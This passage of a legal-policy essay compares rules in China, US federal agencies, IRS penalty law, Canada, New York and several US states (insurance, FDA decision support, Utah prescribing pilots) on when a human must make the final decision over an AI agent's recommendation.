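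Commentary may have added to the confusion. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, presents AI ethics, agents and human-like AI together as developments of July 2026. A national standards committee did issue a new document on agents on 1 July, but it was a set of security guidelines for organisations that deploy them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The guidelines did not turn the Opinions into binding law either.

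A statute might eventually do so. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes. As of December 2026, a company cannot be fined simply for breaking point 6.

### Judges and doctors

Chinese rules are stricter for decisions reserved for professionals. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions telling the country's courts that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible. Anyone who uses a court's AI system may decline its help or stop using it at any time.

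The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions applied this principle to agents in May 2026. Their guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), does not bind courts, but it is much more specific than point 6. It forbids courts from ever giving an agent the power to judge, approve or decide. The judge must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins. An agent carrying out a multi-step process must stop for human confirmation at every key decision.

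The guide also requires developers to use technical means to prevent agents from suggesting a judgment or generating a conclusion at one click, and the system must intercept requests for either. The guide describes the risk as the hollowing out of judicial power. If a judge simply tells an agent to write the judgment, the agent will have found the facts and done the legal reasoning before the judge signs. The guide would bar judges from using an agent like the one in the benefits office, which gave the clerk a recommended refusal and a finished letter.

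This may be hard to maintain in practice. The Opinions encourage judicial agents that review evidence and generate legal documents, and a summary that puts one side's evidence first can influence a judge without suggesting a result. But the guide at least puts the human decision before the draft, when it can still affect the reasoning.

In medicine, the clearest limit on the user's final say concerns prescriptions. In 2022, the National Health Commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued trial rules on online diagnosis and treatment. These rules require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and they forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. AI software also may not replace the doctor during the consultation. The patient cannot waive the prescription rule. A shopper, by contrast, can authorise an agent to do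 nearly anything the shopper could lawfully do alone, because point 6 leaves the boundary largely to the user's wishes.

### The person on the other side of the decision

If a landlord's AI agent rejects a rental application, point 6 gives the final say to the landlord, as the agent's user. It does not even entitle the applicant to know that an agent was involved.

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies that use personal information to make automated decisions to be transparent and produce fair results. It also prohibits unreasonable differences in price or other terms. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's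 turnover for serious violations of the law.

The right to refuse resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Chinese text does not prohibit the automated decision from the start. The landlord's agent may reject the application, and the applicant must then find out and object. Article 24 is broader in that it has no exceptions for contracts or explicit consent, but it is also vaguer, since it does not spell out what must happen after an applicant refuses an automated decision. It is most naturally read as requiring a person to decide the matter afresh, though it does not expressly give the applicant a right to be heard. Because the right covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, a landlord who presses "approve" after two seconds can argue that it does not apply.

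China protects both the users of agents and the people whom a decision affects, but the rule for the people affected is a binding statute, while the user's final say over an agent is still guidance. European data protection law offers less protection to a user whose own agent buys the wrong product, since that purchase is hardly a decision that somebody else has made about the user.

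## United States agencies: who may hold the power to decide

No U.S. federal law gives people a general right to avoid fully automated decisions. Some fields have their own rules, such as Medicare's rules on when an insurer may refuse care. For most federal agency decisions, though, the legal question is which person or body Congress gave the power to decide, and whether they may delegate it.

The closest equivalent to Article 22 is probably a 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act, which is binding but much narrower. It covers agencies that match computer records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit. The agency generally may not refuse or cut a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person notice and a chance to contest it. If the benefits office where the clerk presses "approve" were federal, and its agent found undeclared income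 by matching the application against another agency's records, the office would have to verify that finding before refusing the benefit. But the amendment does not expressly require a person to do the verifying.

### Passing a power on

Federal statutes usually give a power to the head of an agency. The Social Security Act directs the Commissioner of Social Security to decide who is entitled to benefits, but no commissioner could read millions of claims, so other officials decide nearly all of them. Lawyers call it subdelegation when the official or body to whom the law gave a power to decide passes it on.

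A 2004 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. limited agencies' power to delegate decisions to outsiders. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of the local telephone network the established companies had to share with competitors. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that an agency may presumably delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but may delegate them to outsiders only if Congress authorised it. Outsiders may still collect facts and give advice. Williams worried, among other things, that the public cannot easily tell whom to blame when an outsider decides. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, calls Williams's approach restrictive.

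Because software is neither a subordinate nor an outsider, one could argue that an agency never subdelegates anything to it, any more than a customs officer subdelegates to a weighing scale. This argument works well for fixed rules. If officials write a program that refuses every applicant with an income above a certain limit, they have made that decision themselves for every applicant. The argument works much less well for an agent that reads a medical history and concludes that the applicant can work, since no official reached that conclusion in advance. If a vendor built the agent and the office cannot inspect how it weighs evidence, the arrangement starts to resemble the Commission's, except that there are no state regulators who can be held responsible.

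No leading federal case settles whether software may hold an agency's power to decide. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, stress that human officials make errors and have biases too, and they think the legality of automation depends on when and how agencies use it. *The Automated Administrative State* is more restrictive, arguing that agencies should adopt tools only where doing so strengthens the basis of their legitimacy. A court would probably look for an official who adopted the software's output as the agency's decision. If a clerk presses "approve", the agency can easily point to her as that official, because it may delegate the power to a subordinate and the AI agent has only advised her.

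Torkin Manes, a Toronto law firm, describes a stricter ruling from another court, based on the maxim that a delegate may not delegate. The court accepted AI for research and administrative tasks, but held that an adjudicator could not let AI draft a decision. If that rule applied to the benefits office, the refusal would fail even if the clerk had studied the file, because the agent wrote the reasons.

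### Whether the official read the file

In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture issued an order setting maximum charges for firms that sold livestock on commission at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. The statute entitled them to a full hearing. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that the order could not stand if the allegation was true.

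Hughes did not mean this literally. An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the official who decided then considered and appraised it. An agent that summarises a file does roughly what those subordinates did, so the clerk who relies on its summary might comply. She would not comply if she pressed the button without considering the evidence in any form.

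The dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. In the 1941 case, the trial court had let the firms question the Secretary in person about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the trial court should never have allowed this. Courts do not probe a judge's reasoning, and he thought they owed the Secretary the same respect. Since 1971, the Court has required challengers to make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can question officials who have made formal findings.

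Together, these rulings impose a duty and make its breach very hard to prove. An applicant who suspects that the clerk never opened the file needs strong evidence before anyone may question the clerk, who is usually the only person who knows. The 1941 rule is defensible, since agencies would get little done if every disappointed applicant could cross-examine an official, but it also protects careless officials. The 1936 duty grew out of a statutory right to a hearing, so it does not obviously extend to every routine application.

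Software could change this, because it can record what people do. If the office's system logged that the clerk opened no documents and approved the refusal after two seconds, the applicant could argue that the log shows the clerk's conduct and not her mental processes. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and the log may no longer exist by then. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported in August on the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under that guidance, an agency's use of an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, and much depends on whether the agency relies on the material in making decisions. The agent's recommendation would probably qualify as a record, but a log of the clerk's clicks might not. Even some AI materials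 that are records count as "transitory", which means that the agency may destroy them once it no longer needs them.

### A superior who can reverse, and reasons on paper

In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court considered patent judges who could cancel a patent without any superior having the power to change their ruling. The Court held that this violated the Constitution's rules on appointing officers, because the judges had not gone through the appointment process required for the most senior officers. Its remedy was to let the director of the patent office review their decisions, though the director does not have to review many of them.

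The Court's ruling was about people, and software is not an officer. By analogy, though, a federal agency would take a risk if it let an agent issue refusals that no properly appointed superior could reverse. The agency could probably remove that risk by giving such a superior the power to reverse them, though the power might rarely be used. A human would then be on the loop, able to step in, but would not have to be in the loop, approving each refusal. When the patent case went back for review, the director's post was vacant. A lower-ranking official performing the director's functions declined to reopen the decision, and an appeals court accepted that in 2022.

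The Administrative Procedure Act also normally requires an agency that denies a written application to briefly state its grounds, and courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. An AI agent can easily write such a statement, perhaps better than a hurried clerk, and the rule doesn't require a person to have thought of the reasons. But if the file contradicts a stated ground, a court can set the refusal aside without asking what the clerk was thinking. This rule is therefore often more useful to the applicant than the 1936 rule.

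The letter is less useful if it is plausible but does not reflect what led the model to recommend refusal. Bell (2021) argues in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that AI's opaqueness and nonintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law, including judging people individually. The clerk can check whether the stated reasons fit the file, but she cannot easily check whether they are what led to the recommendation.

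### A supervisor's approval of a tax penalty

Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, which dates from 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from imposing most tax penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the person who made the initial determination, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved" it in writing. It exempts several named penalties and any other that is "automatically calculated through electronic means". According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Reform Penalty and Interest Provisions* (2024), the IRS imposes penalties electronically in the significant majority of cases.

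The statute does not specify when the supervisor must approve. Taxpayers argue that approval must come before the examiner mentions a penalty, because Congress wanted to stop examiners from using penalties as bargaining chips. The US Tax Court adopted a version of this rule in 2020, requiring approval before the IRS formally communicates the penalty. Appeals courts have been more lenient. The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty* lists five that accept approval any time before assessment (the formal recording of the debt) or, if earlier, before the supervisor loses the discretion to refuse.

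The condition about discretion matters because, as the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) puts it, a supervisor cannot meaningfully approve something that she has no discretion to disapprove. For many penalties, that discretion generally ends when the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, which lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court.

The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), which are binding regulations, adopt the lenient approach. A supervisor must approve a penalty in a notice of deficiency by the day the notice goes out. This deadline does little to stop examiners from using penalties as bargaining chips. In one of the regulations' examples, an examiner sends a taxpayer a report that includes a penalty, the taxpayer agrees to it and signs, and the supervisor approves it afterward. The approval is valid, even though it would come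 too late for a taxpayer who had given in to a bluff. The IRS answers that no court has ever found an employee trying to use a penalty as a bargaining chip. The government's brief adds that examiners are less likely to bluff if they know that somebody will check their work.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the lenient rule, one from a physician (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval*, 2026) and one from a couple facing a $345,000 penalty (Law360, *Stanley Battat, et ux., Petitioners v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2026). The House of Representatives voted for a stricter rule on 1 December 2025 (Leddy, *House Passes Two Taxpayer Protection Bills*). Its *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* would require a supervisor's approval before the IRS sent any written communication about a penalty, but the bill also needs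 the Senate's approval. The 2024 regulations were still in place in August 2026.

The courts require even less of the approval itself. Under the regulations, any writing, including an electronic one, counts if it was meant as approval. The IRS rejected a proposal to require time-stamped digital signatures. In 2008, an appeals court accepted an approval that a supervisor had given with a physical stamp.

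The U.S. Tax Court's *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) concerned how much thought a supervisor must give a penalty before approving it. The company had claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million, and an examiner recommended a penalty of about $45.6 million. The supervisor approved it the day the recommendation arrived and later signed or initialled three more documents. One was a worksheet with a question about whether the company had disclosed the transaction on either of two forms. The company had used a different form, so under the worksheet's instructions the examiner was to skip the question of whether the company had a reasonable basis for its position. The company argued that the supervisor had therefore never considered its defence.

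The court held that a signature was enough. The statute "does not inquire into the time or effort" that a supervisor devotes to the task, and no court had ever required a particular level of substantive review. The judge also held that the supervisor's decision was reasoned in any case. The supervisor had met the company's representatives and taken notes on their argument about disclosure. Although this supervisor evidently gave the matter some thought, the court's main holding would equally protect a supervisor who gave it none. If section 6751(b) governed the benefits office, the clerk's supervisor would have to give the approval but could do so in two seconds.

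### A penalty that an AI drafts

The Tax Court considered the exemption for automatic penalties in 2019, in *Walquist v. Commissioner*. An IRS program had found unreported income and added a 20% penalty. This penalty applies when the understatement exceeds a set threshold, so the program needed only arithmetic. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty* quotes the court's reasoning that software had determined the penalty "mathematically" and without a human examiner. TaxProf Blog's *Lesson from the Tax Court* (2023) suggests that Congress exempted such penalties because they involve no human discretion. That makes sense, since a program that only does arithmetic does not threaten penalties as a bluff. But a commentator in Tax Notes complains that the least sophisticated taxpayers mostly get automatic penalties, while the most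 sophisticated get layers of review.

Under the 2024 regulations, a penalty stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges it and an IRS employee considers the response before assessment. A letter that only asks for more time does not count. If the taxpayer challenges the penalty but nobody reads the letter, the penalty is still automatic as the regulations are worded, and needs no approval. When a commenter raised this, the IRS replied that its policy is to consider such letters fully and fairly. It added that no individual would have made a determination in such a case, so there would be no supervisor to approve it.

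The exemption was written for arithmetic, but an AI agent can do much more. If an agent reviews a return, concludes that the taxpayer was negligent and drafts a penalty, the ordinary rule applies when an examiner adopts the draft and sends it to a supervisor. The regulations count a proposal only when someone makes it to the taxpayer or to a supervisor, so the examiner proposed the penalty even though the idea came from the agent. The ordinary rule also seems to cover the IRS's pilot agent for fraud cases, since a person still decides.

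If the system sends the notice to the taxpayer by itself, the regulations, read literally, exempt this penalty, because an IRS computer program has automatically generated the notice that proposes it. But the statute exempts only penalties that are automatically "calculated", and deciding whether somebody was careless is hardly a calculation. The apparent reason for the exemption does not apply here either, since the agent is making the kind of judgment that a supervisor would normally check. A court might well refuse to apply the exemption. The statute would then require approval by the supervisor of an "individual", and because an agent is not an individual, the IRS might be unable to impose the penalty at all unless an employee took it over.

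The IRS may not be able to rely on its regulations in such a case. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the Court of Federal Claims struck down a different Treasury regulation, for which the government had relied on its general power to make "needful rules". The definition of an automatic penalty rests on the same power.

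If an employee glances at each of the agent's notices and clicks "send", the notice is no longer fully automatic, so the employee has probably proposed the penalty and a supervisor must approve it. The IRS would then need two people in the process, whereas full automation might require none. This gives an agency that is short of staff a strong reason to automate completely.

### Federal guidance on high-impact AI

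The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance that covers the whole executive branch. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), imposes minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum appears to still be in force as of December 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum on language models that agencies buy, refers agencies back to it. Agencies must follow M-25-21, but it creates no rights for the public, so an applicant cannot sue an agency merely for ignoring it.

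Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once a person has genuinely taken part. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding applications for critical federal benefits or for detecting benefit fraud, the task that Michigan's unemployment software handled badly. The clerk's office would therefore have to test the agent, assess its impact, train the clerk and provide suitable human oversight. It would also have to give applicants a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an existing appeals process may meet this requirement. The memorandum does not require the clerk to approve each refusal.

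The office could try to avoid these duties by arguing that her own reading of the file, rather than the agent's recommendation, is the principal basis for the refusal. An official would have to put this in writing. The argument resembles SCHUFA's claim that the banks decided, but here the agency itself rules on whether the argument holds. The government's personnel office has already interpreted the rules leniently for hiring. The memorandum lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use, yet Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category.

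Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's own officer broader power to waive any of the directive's requirements, even its list of prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. The waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, which should include M-25-21, but it is not clear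 who would enforce that.

### New York and Canada

New York's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems in delivering public benefits without continuing, meaningful human review. Reviewers needed training, an understanding of the system's limits and the authority to change its decisions. If the clerk worked for the state, her office would have had to show that she met these requirements, which is more than any of the federal rules require.

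Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the act considerably. The remaining binding law appears to deal mainly with an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of automated tools for employment decisions, and protections for public employees. If so, an applicant in New York might learn from the inventory that the agent exists, but could not use the act to require a trained person to review the refusal.

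Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required a human final decision in some cases since it took effect in 2019. It is a government policy, not a statute, and binds most federal departments. A department completes a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, where effects are moderate at most and probably reversible. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision, and the process must also include specific points for human intervention.

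A department with strong enough safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, gets a 15% reduction in its impact score on the questionnaire. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum score, so a system that scores 58% would drop to level II, and the department would no longer need a human final decision. It is reasonable to reward precautions, but these do not require a person to review the applicant's file.

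A system that recommends refusing a benefit could be level II or level III, depending on how badly and for how long a refusal would hurt the applicant. At level II, the office could remove the clerk altogether. At level III, she would have to make the final decision, and people would also have to intervene earlier in the process. For example, the office might have her confirm which records the agent should use before it drafts anything, when she could still notice that a medical certificate was missing.

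## Medicine: decisions reserved for clinicians

In medicine, the power to decide often belongs to a profession, whereas under US agency law it belongs to an office, whose holder can usually delegate it to a subordinate. Many laws reserve certain decisions for a clinician's professional judgment, which legally means a decision by a licensed person who has shown competence and can lose their licence for deciding badly. A hospital's chief executive may therefore have no power to prescribe, even if they outrank every doctor there.

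AI software probably already matches a doctor's competence on some tasks. But it has no licence that a medical board could suspend, so a person or a company has to answer for its mistakes.

### California's SB 1120, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), or SB 1120, has applied to health insurers in the state since January 2025. It governs utilisation review, in which an insurer checks whether the care a doctor requested is medically necessary. An insurer's decision to deny, delay or reduce care based on medical necessity is called an adverse determination.

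Before SB 1120, California already let only competent, licensed clinicians deny or modify requests. But that clause begins "No individual, other than", and an insurer could have argued that a computer program is not an individual. SB 1120 ruled out that argument by providing that the software itself may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity.

The clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the patient's case. The version before an Assembly committee in July 2024 had only "considering". The addition of "reviewing" suggests that reviewers should open the file, although the law sets no minimum review time. Signing refusals in bulk, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, is hard to reconcile with this wording.

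The ban on delay is harder to apply. An agent that approves easy requests in seconds and sends doubtful ones to a physician makes the doubtful ones wait because it has not found the care necessary. The law does not define delay, but it gives an insurer up to five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, once the insurer has the information it needs, so a wait within those limits is probably lawful. An agent that kept asking the patient's doctor for more records, and so never refused the request, would be much harder to defend legally, because an insurer may request only information that is reasonably necessary.

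The law also requires the software to use the patient's own history, the circumstances that the requesting doctor describes and other relevant records, and not to rely solely on group data. Suppose a tool predicts that a patient with a broken hip will need 17 days of rehabilitation because similar patients did. It cannot base its recommendation on that prediction alone. If the records show that the patient also has Parkinson's disease, it must take that into account.

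The software also must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking", which the law does not define. Another clause already forbids outright refusals by software, so this phrase presumably forbids something more. It most likely targets a process in which a physician signs but the software has in effect decided, for instance because the insurer disciplines reviewers who depart from the software's recommendations. The phrase might also protect the treating doctor, since the law mostly uses "provider" for the person requesting care. On that reading, a tool that replaced the requested drug with a cheaper one might supplant the doctor's decision even if a reviewer approved the change.

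An agent can probably approve a request by itself. On either reading, an automatic approval doesn't supplant anyone's decision, because the patient gets what the doctor ordered. Elsewhere, the law also implies that ordinary "health plan personnel" may approve requests. Under one sentence, only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", which taken alone would cover approvals too, but that sentence refers back to the older clause on denials and modifications.

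A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime. The regulator can also fine it for each failure and inspect the software.

Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis for the July hearing, says they wanted to remove the requirement that a licensed clinician give final approval to decisions involving AI. In the letter it quotes, the associations objected more narrowly that the reviewer would need the same specialty as the requesting doctor or a similar one, which they thought would add costs. They also said that insurers already did not use such tools in isolation. Both accounts may be accurate, because the paragraph the associations wanted to delete seems to have contained both requirements. The enacted law still requires a clinician's decision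 but has no specialty requirement.

### Medicare Advantage and other states

SB 1120 does not protect every insured Californian. Federal law generally exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. It also sets its own rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of the people on Medicare.

Those rules are binding, and the main ones on reviewing refusals have applied since 2024. Before a plan refuses all or part of a request for care as not medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the request. The reviewer does not always need to have the same specialty as the treating doctor. If the patient appeals, a physician who took no part in the first decision must reconsider it.

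The federal agency that runs Medicare told plans in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to help make decisions, as long as they base each one on the individual patient's circumstances. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, but it may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. A class action filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of doing roughly this with an algorithm called nH Predict, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted when it considered SB 1120.

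Other states have since passed binding laws that vary in strictness. If an insurer's agent recommends refusing a knee operation, and a physician then reads the file and agrees, the refusal is lawful in California because the physician made the decision. The same should be true in Maryland, whose law took effect in October 2025 and closely follows California's.

Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, is looser. It bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for an adverse determination, so the refusal would be lawful there too. It might be lawful even if the physician had only glanced at the file, since the insurer could argue that the physician's agreement was a second basis.

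Arizona is stricter about the physician's conduct. Since July 2026, a medical director there has had to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. One advantage of this rule is that it applies equally to recommendations from software and from nurses. Enforcing it would still require finding out what the director was thinking, the same difficulty American courts had with the Secretary of Agriculture.

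Texas's 2025 law is the strictest about software. It bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. If an agent's recommendation influenced the physician, a patient could argue that the system partly made the decision, even if the physician read the file carefully. The insurer would reply that a recommendation is not a determination. Until a court settles the point, a cautious insurer in Texas would let its agent gather records and approve requests, but not recommend refusals.

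### Why the rules guard refusals

None of these laws requires that a clinician make the decision to approve care. The main reason is probably that a wrong refusal can injure a patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, and insurers already have a reason to avoid that loss. An approval also follows a clinician's judgment, because the treating doctor has already decided that the patient needs the care.

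Approvals can also cause harm, because unnecessary surgery can hurt people and everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. But requiring a physician to approve every routine scan would delay care for patients whose doctors had made no mistake.

Because of this asymmetry, an insurer's agent could receive 1,000 requests, approve 800 immediately and send 200 to a physician. This sensibly directs the physician's time to cases where a patient might lose something. But the physician then sees only files that the software declined to approve, and may come to expect a refusal. The insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some of the easy cases without labelling them.

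The asymmetry also assumes that the clinician has no strong reason to refuse. A federal trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) casts doubt on that assumption. Since January 2026, technology companies have used AI to help review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Traditional Medicare had previously required advance authorisation for very little. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years.

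Under WISeR's terms, an appropriately licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. The clinician therefore works for a business that generally earns more when it refuses requests. Refusing badly could put the clinician's licence at risk, but having a licence does not make the clinician independent. Doctors have some protection, since they can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They can also skip the advance request, in which case the company reviews the claim after treatment and Medicare may not pay.

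### The FDA's test for decision support

Insurance laws forbid software from making certain decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, instead applies a rule that rewards developers for leaving the decision to a clinician.

A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

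- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

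If the software fails any of these conditions, it remains a device, and the developer may need the FDA's permission before selling it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form on 29 January, is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the statute.

For the fourth condition, the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling identify the information the software needs and describe in plain language its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data, so that the professional can apply their own judgment "when making the final decision".

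The FDA does not intend to enforce its medical device rules against software that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions, if the software shows the doctor the basis for its suggestion and the doctor decides whether to prescribe. If the developer removes the doctor and lets the software send the prescription to a pharmacy, the rules apply, even though the underlying model is the same. Developers therefore have a considerable incentive to keep a human decision, because it can save them the time and expense of getting the product through the FDA.

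The 2026 guidance made the test easier to pass. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, notes that exempt software could previously offer only a list of recommendations. The FDA will now also tolerate a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable because padding a list with bad options helps nobody, but it also lets a doctor accept a recommendation without the thought, however slight, that choosing from a list requires.

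The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation and because automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can escape enforcement, but software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot. According to the law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not made clear when a decision counts as time-critical. Clinicians may also lack time to review recommendations for less urgent decisions, for instance when a doctor has ten minutes per patient.

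The larger weakness is that the test depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible. A developer can pass by displaying the evidence clearly, even if most doctors never look at it. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability tests, but it sets no minimum for how often doctors must review the evidence or disagree. When the model is complex, even a diligent doctor who checks the inputs and the validation results cannot retrace how it got from one patient's data to its recommendation. Experiments can test whether clinicians who use AI exercise independent judgment.

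### Utah's prescribing pilots

With prescriptions, the law requires a clinician to make the decision to approve, but not the decision to refuse. A wrong prescription can harm a patient directly, while a patient can still see a doctor if software refuses to prescribe. Utah is testing whether an AI can take over some of these approvals.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that temporarily exempt a company from particular state rules. The first agreement on prescriptions, signed in January 2026, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal. In the second, a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample.

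The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, it argued that only licensed practitioners should handle renewals because each one requires clinical decisions, such as whether to adjust the dose or whether a new drug interaction has arisen. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, but the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

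That answer was fair for the first phase, but the pilot is designed to move beyond it. The board's objection is also mainly about competence, so good results could eventually resolve it. They would not, however, give the AI a licence to lose, which is the other part of professional judgment. Utah's partial substitute is an insurance requirement. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical outputs. An insurer can compensate a patient and raise Doctronic's premiums, but it cannot revoke anyone's licence to practise.

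Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. The 97% figure should be treated with some caution, because the second physician apparently saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate.

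The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a clinician instead of renewing. Physicians thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state has started an independent review. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet.

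Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI issues initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah scan their faces with an app and answer questions, and the AI selects a topical acne treatment from preapproved options. It does not prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

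The company gives somewhat different details in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026). Two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, and the monthly sample in the last stage is 10%, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

A physician is therefore in the loop only in the first stage. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician reviews the case, so the physician can stop the treatment but not prevent it from starting. This risk seems modest for acne cream but would be much harder to accept for a blood thinner.

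To move to the next stage, Nolla's AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so a pilot that began in early October cannot reach the third before late December 2026.

A physician who approves everything unread agrees with the AI 100% of the time, so careless review would help the company reach the 95% threshold for removing the physician. Using two independent physicians makes this less likely, as does a comparison that the state expects companies to publish. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to how often human reviewers disagree with each other. If physicians disagreed with each other in 8% of cases but with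 the AI in only 1%, they might not be deciding independently.

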